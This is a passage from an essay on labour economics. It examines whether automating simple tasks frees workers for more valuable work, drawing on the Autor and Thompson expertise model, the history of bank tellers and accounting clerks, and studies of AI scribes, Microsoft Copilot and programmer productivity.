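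Those steps did tend to come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the same data at random. After allowing for the type of occupation or activity, AI was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a step if it did the one immediately before or after, among similar tasks in different occupations. Steps two places away made no clear difference. Scattered steps were linked to less AI use only in the business processes. In the occupations, the estimates were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

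These are all associations, and none measures time saved. The average run in the Claude data, which Anthropic published in 2025, was 1.45 steps, so long chains were rare. Models have become more reliable since then, which should make longer chains worthwhile.

### When machines can do the valuable work too

Chains already weaken the idea that machines take the simple work and leave the rest, because chains include steps that people do better, and progress in AI weakens it further. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its tasks are mostly software work, which takes years to learn. On METR's original chart, the horizons of the leading models doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty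 and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities of public models relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The November update added much longer tasks and showed that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could be as short as 9 hours or as long as 46.

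A more serious doubt is whether these results carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also found that AI models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, the models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

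AI's remaining weaknesses seem to depend more on how easy the work is to check than on how simple it is. Programming is easy to check and well paid, while calming a nervous client is hard to check and many firms pay little for it. So the tasks left for people may not be the valuable ones. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that if a machine takes a job's most complex tasks, more people can do what remains and wages tend to fall.

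Freeing the clerk's morning added $240 because it allowed four more hours of advice, each worth $60. If AI could give equally good advice for $10 an hour, the firm would pay no more than $10 for an hour of the clerk's advice, and the freed morning would be worth at most $40.

### The reply from comparative advantage

Economists usually reply that people can still be useful when a machine is better than them at everything. Each task should go to whoever gives up less other work by doing it, which is called having a comparative advantage. Imagine that the clerk's firm has eight hours of AI time a day, and the clerk also works eight hours. In an hour, the AI can process 100 invoices or write 10 letters of advice, and the clerk can process 20 invoices or write 5 letters. In the time it takes to write one letter, the AI could process 10 invoices, but the clerk could process only 4. If the firm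 has 800 invoices a day, it should give them all to the AI and have the clerk write 40 letters. If the clerk spent the day on invoices instead, the AI would process the rest and have time to write only 16 letters.

The example works because AI time is scarce. If the firm could rent another hour of it for $2 and get ten letters, the five letters the clerk writes in an hour would be worth $1. The clerk would still have a comparative advantage in writing letters but couldn't live on $1 an hour.

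Comparative advantage can also send people to the simple work, the opposite of what advocates of automation promise. If the AI wrote 50 letters an hour instead of 10, it could process only 2 invoices in the time it takes to write a letter, so the clerk should process the invoices while the AI writes the letters.

The reply also assumes that a firm can assign each task separately, but travellers file their own receipts even when their time would be better spent on something else. In the chain of three steps, the worker had the advantage on two but did neither. Demirer and colleagues prove that, however large a person's advantage at a step, some set of neighbouring steps would make it cheaper to give that step to AI. In their model, making AI more reliable never returns a step to people. The model has a fixed list of steps and leaves out new tasks that people might move to, so this result isn't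 a forecast that human work will disappear. But comparative advantage doesn't support premise 4 either, because it doesn't imply that the work people end up with is worth more than the work they gave up.

### When automation is necessary, sufficient or neither

Automation is necessary to free a worker's time if the task has to be done, handing it to another person would cost more than it saves, and a tool that keeps the worker involved would save too little. Supermarket checkout probably comes close to meeting all three conditions. Entering a tidy pile of invoices doesn't if a junior colleague can do it without much explanation. A machine may still be cheaper than the junior colleague, which is a good reason to use one, but the benefit is then the money saved, because delegating the task would also have freed the worker's time.

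Whether automation is sufficient depends on the goal. Automating an unread weekly report is enough to free the hours it takes, though cancelling the report would free them too. For the worker to produce something more valuable in those hours, they must be able to do the more valuable task, there must be demand for more of it, and it must not be available from a machine at a lower price. At the practice with two tax reviewers, automating the drafting is neither necessary nor sufficient for finishing more cases, because the drafters already have spare time and can't do the reviews.

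## What happens to pay and employment when a job loses its simple tasks

Automating a clerk's bookkeeping can make the clerk's remaining work more valuable to the firm, but the firm won't necessarily pay the clerk more. Pay depends partly on how many other people could do the remaining work, and the number of jobs depends on how much of that work customers will buy.

Two American occupations show how differently this can turn out. In 1980, accounting clerks spent much of their time recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, kept inventories and worked out prices. Computers then took over a lot of the routine work in both jobs. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson compared the results, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

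| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Nearly a third of accounting clerk jobs disappeared, and average pay in the occupation rose by 39 percent, compared with roughly a quarter across all occupations over the same period. The number of inventory clerks almost tripled, while their pay fell by 13 percent. An exposure index would not have shown this difference, because computers could do a large part of both jobs.

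### Expertise as a barrier to entry

Autor and Thompson explain the difference with two assumptions. They assume that expertise is ranked, so a worker can do any task at or below their level but none above it. They also assume that occupations bundle tasks, so everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't.

Whether a task counts as expert depends on the occupation. Proofreading is a simple task for a professor but one of the harder ones for an editorial assistant, so software that automates it can remove inexpert work from the professor's job and expert work from the assistant's.

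If machines take the inexpert tasks, workers spend more of their time on things that few other people can do. Autor and Thompson predict that pay will then rise and employment will fall, compared with other occupations. If machines take the expert tasks, people who lacked the expertise can now do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Accounting software did the filing and arithmetic and left accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Scanners and tracking systems did the inventory clerks' calculations and left them with counting and stocking. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson adds that taxi drivers' pay fell and their number grew when GPS arrived and their knowledge of local streets lost its value.

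A job can go through both changes. Autor and Thompson point out that inventory systems took much of the thinking out of Amazon's warehouse jobs. Robots may now take the simple work that was left, which would make the remaining jobs scarcer and better paid.

In the formal model, tasks that need expertise run from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty, and machines can do every task up to a level I, which rises over time. A worker with expertise e can hold a job whose hardest task is φ if

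φ ≤ max(e, I)

Suppose a job's hardest task is at 0.6 and a worker's expertise is 0.4. When I reaches 0.5, machines do most of the job's easier tasks, but the worker still can't do the hardest ones. The people who can are more productive and earn more. When I reaches 0.6, machines do the hardest task as well, leaving only generic work such as greeting customers, so anyone can enter the job, including this worker. Employment jumps, and pay immediately drops to the level of other jobs that need no expertise. The O-ring illustration had a similar sudden drop. Automation in this model always raises total output while making somebody worse off.

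The model also doesn't match what happened to accounting clerks. In its formula, entry depends on a job's hardest task, which stays the same when simple tasks are removed. Everyone in the job could already do that task, so nobody stops qualifying. Employment in the job therefore stays constant in the model and falls only relative to jobs that have just become easier to enter, but the actual number of accounting clerks fell by half a million. In their data analysis, Autor and Thompson use the average expertise of a job's tasks instead of the maximum. That makes sense if some clerks did mostly simple work and couldn't have done the rest. But then the bundling assumption doesn't quite hold, and premise 5, that the worker shares in the gain, is most doubtful for those clerks.

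### Measuring expertise with rare words

Autor and Thompson used the wording of official task descriptions to score the expertise in thousands of tasks without judging each one. Specialists save time by using words that outsiders rarely meet. A word indicates expertise if it is rare and its subject is easy to guess. "Elasticity" usually refers to economics, while "pernicious" is also rare but could appear in writing about almost anything.

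The scores come from a word-frequency guide for educators, based on 60,000 samples of text. A word's score is 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4), where U is the word's frequency, weighted by how evenly it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted the scores from 100, so a higher number means more expertise, and averaged them for each task and then each occupation. Because "mop" would otherwise look like a technical term, they also adjusted the extremes using a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know.

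This measure is crude, but it predicts pay. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 more in 2018 (for small changes, a log point is close to 1 percent). With controls for education and broad type of occupation, the differences shrink to 7 and 12 log points. Autor and Thompson's essay *Beyond Job Displacement* presents the larger figures as if they already included those controls. The measure works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

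Autor and Thompson then compared the government's 1977 dictionary of occupations with the 2018 O*NET database to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. The two sources describe the same tasks in different words, so the researchers used an AI model to turn each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and treated two tasks as the same if their numbers were close enough. They chose the cut-off by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as added.

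File clerks, for example, lost about 13 percent of their tasks, including operating a keypunch. These tasks scored well below the rest of the job on expertise, so losing them raised the job's average by 0.23 standard deviations. But file clerks also gained the task of entering data into computer systems, which scored even lower and lowered the average by 0.28, leaving the job slightly less expert than before.

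### Results for 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. Each row of the table shows the result for one factor with the other held constant, after allowing for differences between 12 broad groups of occupations.

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
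| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

A change in the expertise a job requires works like a change in the supply of workers, so pay and employment move in opposite directions. They move in the same direction when the number of tasks changes, because that works like a change in demand for workers.

The effects on pay are modest. Clerical work gained more expertise than any other broad group, but the gain was only about 0.12 standard deviations over the whole period, which corresponds to around 2 percent more pay. Changes in expertise explain about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth that the other factors do not explain.

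A job that loses simple tasks also has fewer tasks, so both rows apply at once. Autor and Thompson also estimated the effects of removed tasks separately from those of added ones. By those estimates, the file clerks' lost tasks would raise pay by about 3 percent because the job requires more expertise, and lower it by about 3 percent because the job has fewer tasks. Both changes would reduce employment, by roughly 30 percent in total compared with other occupations. The estimated effect of fewer tasks on pay is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero. Even then, the gain in pay would be small compared with the loss of jobs.

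Because these are correlations, Autor and Thompson added a test based on computerisation. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Two-thirds of the tasks that actually disappeared were routine. Relative pay fell in occupations where the calculation predicted a drop in expertise and rose where it predicted an increase. This helps to explain why routine jobs have become scarcer without consistently paying less.

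The employment prediction did less well. It held clearly only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, probably because of automation and foreign trade: telephone operators, office machine operators, lathe operators, and textile machine operators. The model assumes that every job includes some work machines can't do, so it is reasonable to exclude jobs that seem to break this assumption. But those jobs are also the relevant ones for anyone worried that AI will take over nearly everything a worker does.

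Klein Teeselink and Carey tested the expertise idea on AI. They analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Advertisements fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialised parts. The rise in pay was slight over two and a half years, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

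Their employment results may contradict the theory. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), they show job losses only where AI lowers the expertise a job needs, which is where Autor and Thompson predict more jobs. Newcomers may take more than a few years to move into jobs that have become easier to enter, and job advertisements are an imperfect measure of employment. But so far, the evidence on AI supports the theory's prediction about pay better than its prediction about jobs.

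### Whether customers buy more

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Software made each clerk more productive, and firms may have run out of extra bookkeeping for them to do. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming a demand elasticity above 1.

Klinova and Korinek's example of a tool that raises output per hour by 10 percent shows how much depends on that assumption. If sales don't change, the firm needs 1/1.1 times as many workers, or 9.1 percent fewer. Now suppose that labour is the firm's only cost and that it passes all the savings on to customers. The price falls to 1/1.1 of its old level, and sales rise by a factor of 1.1 to the power ε, where ε is the elasticity. Since each worker produces 1.1 times as much, employment changes by a factor of

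1.1^ε / 1.1 = 1.1^(ε − 1)

| Demand elasticity | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| 0 | −9.1% |
| 0.5 | −4.7% |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +10% |

Both assumptions make the outcome look better for workers. If the firm keeps the savings as profit, the price stays the same and the firm needs 9.1 percent fewer workers, whatever the elasticity. If labour makes up only half of the firm's costs, the price falls by about 4.5 percent, and the elasticity must be slightly above 2 to keep employment steady.

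Cloth is a famous case of elastic demand. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. The number of factory weavers still grew, because people bought so much more cloth as it got cheaper. Factory wages stagnated for decades, and weavers' pay rose sharply only late in the century, after technical skills and training became standardised. Demand for bookkeeping is probably less elastic, since a company needs only one set of accounts however cheap they are.

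Scarce expertise and saturated demand both predict fewer accounting clerks, so the fall in employment doesn't show which explanation is right. If few people qualify, employers have to compete for them, which should raise pay. If firms just need fewer clerks, we would not expect pay to rise faster than elsewhere. The rise in accounting clerks' pay therefore favours the expertise explanation, as long as the same kind of clerk is being paid more.

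### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the usual example of workers who kept their jobs after machines took over the simple tasks. American banks installed the first cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. According to Bessen, the average number of tellers needed to run an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Deregulation also contributed to the increase.

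Cutting the number of tellers per urban branch from 20 to 13 while increasing the number of branches by 43 percent would have reduced the number of urban tellers by about 7 percent. Bessen reports that the total number of teller jobs did not decrease, but the urban figures suggest that rising demand offset less of the job loss from automation than the popular version of the story implies.

Bessen also argues that tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable, because banks relied on tellers to build relationships with customers and sell services. It is less clear that the job became more expert. Autor and Thompson classified all of the tellers' 1977 tasks as routine, so removing those tasks would have left nothing to score, and they had to leave tellers out of the computerisation test. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' current description, the job still consists mainly of routine transactions,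 and tellers refer customers who want a financial product to someone else. The job typically requires a high-school diploma and brief training. Its median pay in 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all occupations.

Some of the more demanding work went to people other than tellers. As branches concentrated on managing customer relationships, banks hired more loan officers, credit analysts and personal bankers, according to an article in Fortune (2026). The article attributes the eventual decline in teller jobs to mobile banking, which from about 2010 removed the need to visit a branch, whereas cash machines had automated only one task. The share of customers who mainly banked at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, links the spread of online and mobile banking to a surge in branch closures, especially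 at large banks.

Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, and job advertisements for tellers by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 13 percent fewer by 2035. One reason it gives is that better cash machines will free tellers to concentrate on the most complex customer service. This is almost exactly the benefit claimed in premise 4, but the Bureau expects it to reduce demand for tellers.

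Demand for bank branches offset the effect of cash machines on teller jobs for a couple of decades, until another technology reduced that demand. A study that ended in 2004 would have missed the drop in demand, and studies of AI so far cover only a few years.

### When firms redraw the job

Autor and Thompson assume that the remaining tasks stay with the workers who already do them, but firms can move those tasks. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how firms decide which tasks to combine into a job. In his model, a job's pay depends on its most expert task. As in Demirer and colleagues' model, firms weigh the cost of paying an expert to do simple tasks against the cost of handing work from one worker to another.

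Automation can make jobs narrower or broader. A machine with standardised inputs and outputs tends to split a job, since the people on either side of it don't need to know each other's work. A machine that requires knowledge of the particular case tends to broaden the job of whoever has that knowledge. AI that only makes it easier to pass on context can change how tasks are divided between jobs without automating any of them. Demirer and colleagues find similar opposing effects when AI reduces the skill a job requires. It becomes cheaper to have one worker do several tasks, but also cheaper to have workers spend time handing tasks over.

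Suppose software takes over the accounting clerk's invoices and leaves four hours of advising. The firm could have the clerk advise all day, as the original argument assumes, or give the advising to its accountants and eliminate the clerk's job. Gans finds that automating a task can eliminate the less expert role that did it, even when a top job survives because its tasks belong together.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs by how easily their tasks can be separated. In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the job becomes narrower, which leads to job losses if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, one person has to do all the tasks, so AI improves that person's work without replacing them. The clerk's prospects depend on whether the same person needs to both handle a client's invoices and advise the client. That probably isn't necessary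 if software can pass on everything the adviser needs to know.

When employers change which tasks make up a job, they also change which skills earn money. Gans imagines a radiologist who classifies images and consults with other doctors, while a separate technical specialist checks quality and oversees the software. If AI reads the images, the hospital could have the radiologist oversee the AI as well, or it could keep the two roles apart. Skill at reading images, which used to justify the radiologist's pay, may stop mattering, and skill at overseeing software may become important instead. Researchers who assume the job still consists of the same tasks would miss this change. In an earlier version of his paper, Gans showed that they can mistake a rise in pay caused by AI for a fall, or the reverse.

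Occupations also increasingly share tasks, according to *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026), which tracks tasks over four decades. This matters for the expertise theory because Autor and Thompson compare each task only with others in the same occupation. A clerk's remaining tasks may be expert by that standard but not scarce if people in several other occupations can also do them.

### What average pay can hide

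Suppose an office has five clerks who earn $12 an hour and mostly enter data, and five who earn $20 and handle the difficult accounts. The ten clerks average $16. Software takes over the data entry, and the office dismisses the five lower-paid clerks. Average pay rises 25 percent, to $20, although the remaining clerks earn the same as before.

Autor and Thompson tried to address this problem by separating changes in who does a job from changes in what the job pays. Their analysis suggested that both contributed, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much each did.

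Their figures for accounting clerks allow a rough check, using averages of log pay as they did. Average pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 while 510,000 jobs were lost. If pay had stayed the same for every kind of clerk, the lost jobs must have paid little more than $6 an hour to produce that rise. That seems too low, so pay for the surviving jobs almost certainly rose. But pay rose in most occupations, and the national average grew by about a quarter. If every kind of clerk's pay grew that much, the rest of the increase could be explained by the lost jobs having paid $10 or $11 in 1980, when the surviving ones paid about $14.50. That could easily be the difference between a junior clerk and a senior one. So the loss of lower-paid jobs could account for all of the accounting clerks' above-average pay growth, and saturated demand would then fit the evidence about as well as scarce expertise does.

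Averages can also hide differences among the workers who stay. Bessen describes how the top tenth of graphic designers taught themselves to design for the web and then for phones, and earned high pay as a result. The median designer still worked mainly in print, and median pay had stagnated for 30 years.

Workers who no longer qualify for a job may lose out without being dismissed. Thompson suggests that when automation leaves a role with fewer but better-paid people, employers can often adjust by not replacing those who leave. An accounting firm, for example, can avoid dismissing clerks by no longer hiring school-leavers who would have started by entering invoices.

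## Where the saved hours go: what studies have measured

The accounting clerk's firm gained $240 a day because the clerk spent the freed morning advising clients. The clerk might instead have caught up on email, taken a longer lunch or processed more invoices. Researchers have followed accountants, doctors, office staff and programmers who use AI, and each group seems to have used the saved time differently. Most of the tools in these studies speed up a task but leave the worker in charge of it, so the evidence on premise 4 comes mainly from augmentation.

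Time saved, output and value are different things, though they are easy to confuse. If software cuts two hours from a clerk's data entry, output rises only if the clerk then does more work, such as advising another client, and the extra work has value only if someone is better off for it. Researchers can measure time precisely from computer logs without learning anything about output or value.

### Accountants who do less data entry

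Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms, working with a company that sells AI-based accounting software. The software classifies transactions, summarises contracts and flags anomalies in the books. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants who used it moved about 8.5 percent of their time, or roughly 3.4 hours of a 40-hour week, from routine data entry to work such as business communication and quality assurance. Firms that used AI also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12 percent more detailed.

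This is the shift that premise 4 describes, if AI caused it. Accountants using AI also supported 55 percent more clients a week, but CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) adds that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly. They may have dealt with the same clients more often rather than served more of them. They also logged 21 percent more billable hours, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*, so they supported about 1.28 times as many clients per billable hour (1.55/1.21). Accountants with heavy workloads have more reason to try AI, so the workload may have come first.

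The sample makes this hard to rule out. Nine of the 277 accountants worked for Choi and Xie's partner firm, and almost all the others used its software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). Only about a tenth of the accountants used AI in their daily routine.

When Choi and Xie registered a further experiment, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), they acknowledged that the accounting firms in their field data had chosen to use AI, so comparing them with other firms could mislead. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants for tasks such as categorising transactions, and to decide by coin flip who would have AI. In April 2025 the registration still listed the experiment as incomplete.

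The move away from data entry is the easiest result to credit to the software, since the software does data entry. It is less certain that the software caused the faster monthly close, because a well-run firm may both adopt new software early and finish its books on time. The AI may also have created some of the extra quality assurance work. MIT Sloan reports that accountants tended to follow the software's suggestions even for uncertain transactions, so somebody has to check for mistakes.

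### Doctors who spend less time on notes

Medicine has better evidence on time because researchers there have run randomised trials. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record, and the doctor checks the draft. If premise 4 holds, doctors should spend the saved time on patients.

In a two-month trial that began in November 2024, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes or to take notes as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time writing notes than the control group, according to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). Doctors with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 percent less, which is indistinguishable from no change. Doctors in both scribe groups used the tool in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15 percent of those who had one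 never used it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The averages may therefore understate what a regular user saves.

Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, where 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants started using a scribe in three randomly assigned waves. They used it for most of their notes and spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. Their work outside clinic hours fell by about 11 minutes, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers removed outliers.

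Neither trial can show whether doctors saw more patients, because neither listed patient numbers as an outcome. The researchers mainly studied time and burnout, and burnout scores improved in both trials. Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care* makes the same criticism of research on AI scribes in general. Most evaluations measure only the minutes saved, so nobody knows whether the time goes to patients or is absorbed by an overloaded system.

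The best evidence on patient numbers comes from a larger study without random assignment. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe, at five American academic health centres between 2023 and 2025. They compared changes over time between clinicians who received a scribe and those who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes on the records system as a whole. It was also associated with 0.49 more visits a week, an increase of 1.7 percent.

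That is a small part of the time saved. Suppose a doctor has three eight-hour clinic days a week and half-hour appointments. The scribe would save about 40 minutes a week on the records system, and half an extra appointment would take 15 of them. The other 25 minutes would go to something else, and Rotenstein and colleagues found no clear change in the time clinicians spent on records outside working hours.

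The half-visit gain needs careful interpretation. In the raw figures, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians who received a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the rest. Scribe users had a smaller decline, not an increase in visits. At four of the five centres clinicians opted in, and those who intended to keep a full schedule may have been keener to have a scribe. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved more time, about 27 minutes of documentation, and delivered one more visit a week. But only 32 percent of users used it that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, and they too had chosen how much to use it.

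Researchers found a somewhat larger increase at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), also one of the five centres. Doctors who adopted scribes had 0.80 more patient encounters a week, or 2.8 percent. The study covered 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom used scribes, according to TechTarget. The adopters also billed for 1.81 more relative value units a week. American insurers use these units to set payments. The study's lead author said that scribes change how doctors code and bill. A more complete note can therefore bring in more money for the same care, so revenue is an imperfect measure of value here.

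The reported gains are larger in emergency departments. In a study at nine National Health Service sites in London, emergency staff with an AI scribe saw 13.4 percent more patients per shift, according to EMJ's *AI-Scribe Shows Major NHS Benefits*. Across all the sites, clinicians spent 23.5 percent more time interacting directly with patients and appointments were 8.2 percent shorter, according to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH-led trial of AI-scribe technology shows transformative benefits for patients and clinicians*. RNZ (2025) reported that doctors in two New Zealand emergency departments saw about one extra patient per shift.

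These results come from pilots, and the hospital that led the London study had already run a successful trial of the same tool, so the figures deserve less weight than the American ones. But there is good reason to expect emergency departments to differ from ordinary clinics, because they usually have people waiting, and a doctor who finishes a note early can call the next patient. In an ordinary clinic, appointments are already booked, so saving four minutes on each of five patients doesn't make room for a sixth unless someone changes the schedule.

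At Wisconsin, some of the AI's value came from replacing virtual scribes, who are typically people taking notes remotely. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of practitioners using these scribes fell from 250 to 35 and that costs fell by $4.4 million. The scribes lost that work, and the health system kept the savings. The AI saved those doctors little additional time because they had already delegated some of their note-taking.

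### Office workers who spend less time on email

Microsoft ran the largest randomised trial of an AI assistant in ordinary office work. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave about half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts text and summarises emails, documents and meetings inside the programs people already use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed both groups for six months using the programs' logs.

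In the November 2025 version of the paper, workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside regular hours. The researchers detected no shift in the tasks that people did. The saving depends on which workers one counts. In the May 2025 version, it averaged 1.3 hours a week across everyone who received access and 3.6 hours among people who used Copilot in more than half the weeks, which is 31 percent of the time the average worker had spent on email before the trial.

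Workers seem to have saved this time while still keeping up with their email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report covering 56 firms, found that people with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues did, and somewhat faster. In the May version of the larger study, people also handled email in blocks, which gave them about four more hours a week in longer stretches for other work. But they did not clearly write more documents or spend more time in Word, and they spent as long in meetings as before.

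Workers may have spent the saved hours on something the logs could not record. The researchers could not read the documents or emails, so they could not tell whether the documents got better. A worker who spent two hours thinking about a client's problem, or visiting the client, would show up only as someone who did less email. The result is therefore good evidence that workers saved time and did not produce more documents, but weak evidence that their work otherwise stayed the same.

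The trial also tested only what individuals do with a tool when the rest of the office stays the same. Each firm could buy just 300 licences, and the typical participant had one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft, found that tasks people could do alone, such as answering email, changed more than tasks that required cooperation. They add that larger shifts in responsibilities probably take time and effort across the whole organisation.

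The time savings may not lead to higher pay either. Dillon and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, where widespread use of AI chatbots at work had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Workers may still have had an easier day. Dillon and colleagues suggest that such changes in how individuals use their time could explain why people are eager to use these tools even though the tools have little effect on their earnings.

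### Korean workers who take a rest

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026) asked workers what had happened to their time and output. They surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 online in May and June 2025. They set quotas by occupation, age and sex, included extra people from small occupations, and weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce.

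Each worker picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the weekly time they spent on each task. They also rated their current output of each task on a scale where 100 was their output before AI. The researchers asked about time and output separately to distinguish people who produced more from people who worked less. About half of workers had used AI for work, and the results on time cover those who had used it in the previous week.

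These users saved 3.8 percent of their working time on average. About half saved little or nothing, while some reported saving more than 20 percent. The biggest savings were in non-routine work. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8 percent less time, and developing educational materials took 9.8 percent less. Ten of the 156 tasks with enough responses took longer, mainly ones that involved physical coordination or customer complaints.

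The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. The share of time that users spent at work but not working, which Suh and Oh call on-the-job leisure, rose by 1.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that workers took the gains mainly as rest.

The correlation is weaker support for this than it appears. If two clerks both start to need 10 percent less time for each invoice, one might process the same number as before and rest, and report saving 10 percent of the time but producing no more. The other might work all day, process 11 percent more invoices, and report saving no time. In an office full of such clerks, the people who saved the most time would report the smallest increases in output, even though average output had risen. A correlation near zero shows that the workers who cut their hours were not also the ones producing more, but overall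 output may still have risen.

In a 40-hour week, the 3.8 percent of time saved is about 90 minutes and the 1.3-percentage-point increase in rest is about 30, so rest seems to explain roughly a third of the time saved. Shorter hours or other tasks could explain the remainder. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and 40 percent of those blamed their own inexperience with AI.

People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours of work a week outside the clinic, but computer records showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. The gap is large, although the two figures cover different work and slightly different groups of doctors. Random errors of this kind in the Korean answers would push the correlation towards zero even if time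 savings did lead to more output.

Suh and Oh found that workers who saved more time reported a greater improvement in job satisfaction, even after allowing for changes in output. The link was modest: saving 10 percent of working time was associated with an improvement of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Premise 5 can therefore hold where premise 4 fails, because a worker who uses the saved time to rest shares in the gain even if the employer gets no higher-value work.

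Survey respondents also said which tasks gave them a sense of achievement. The share of time spent on these tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. AI can take over parts of a job that people like, and they may then spend the freed time on work they find less fulfilling.

### Programmers who produce more code

Programming is the clearest case of saved time turning into more of the same work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before adding it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year.

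The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, and most of the gain came as developers used the tools more.

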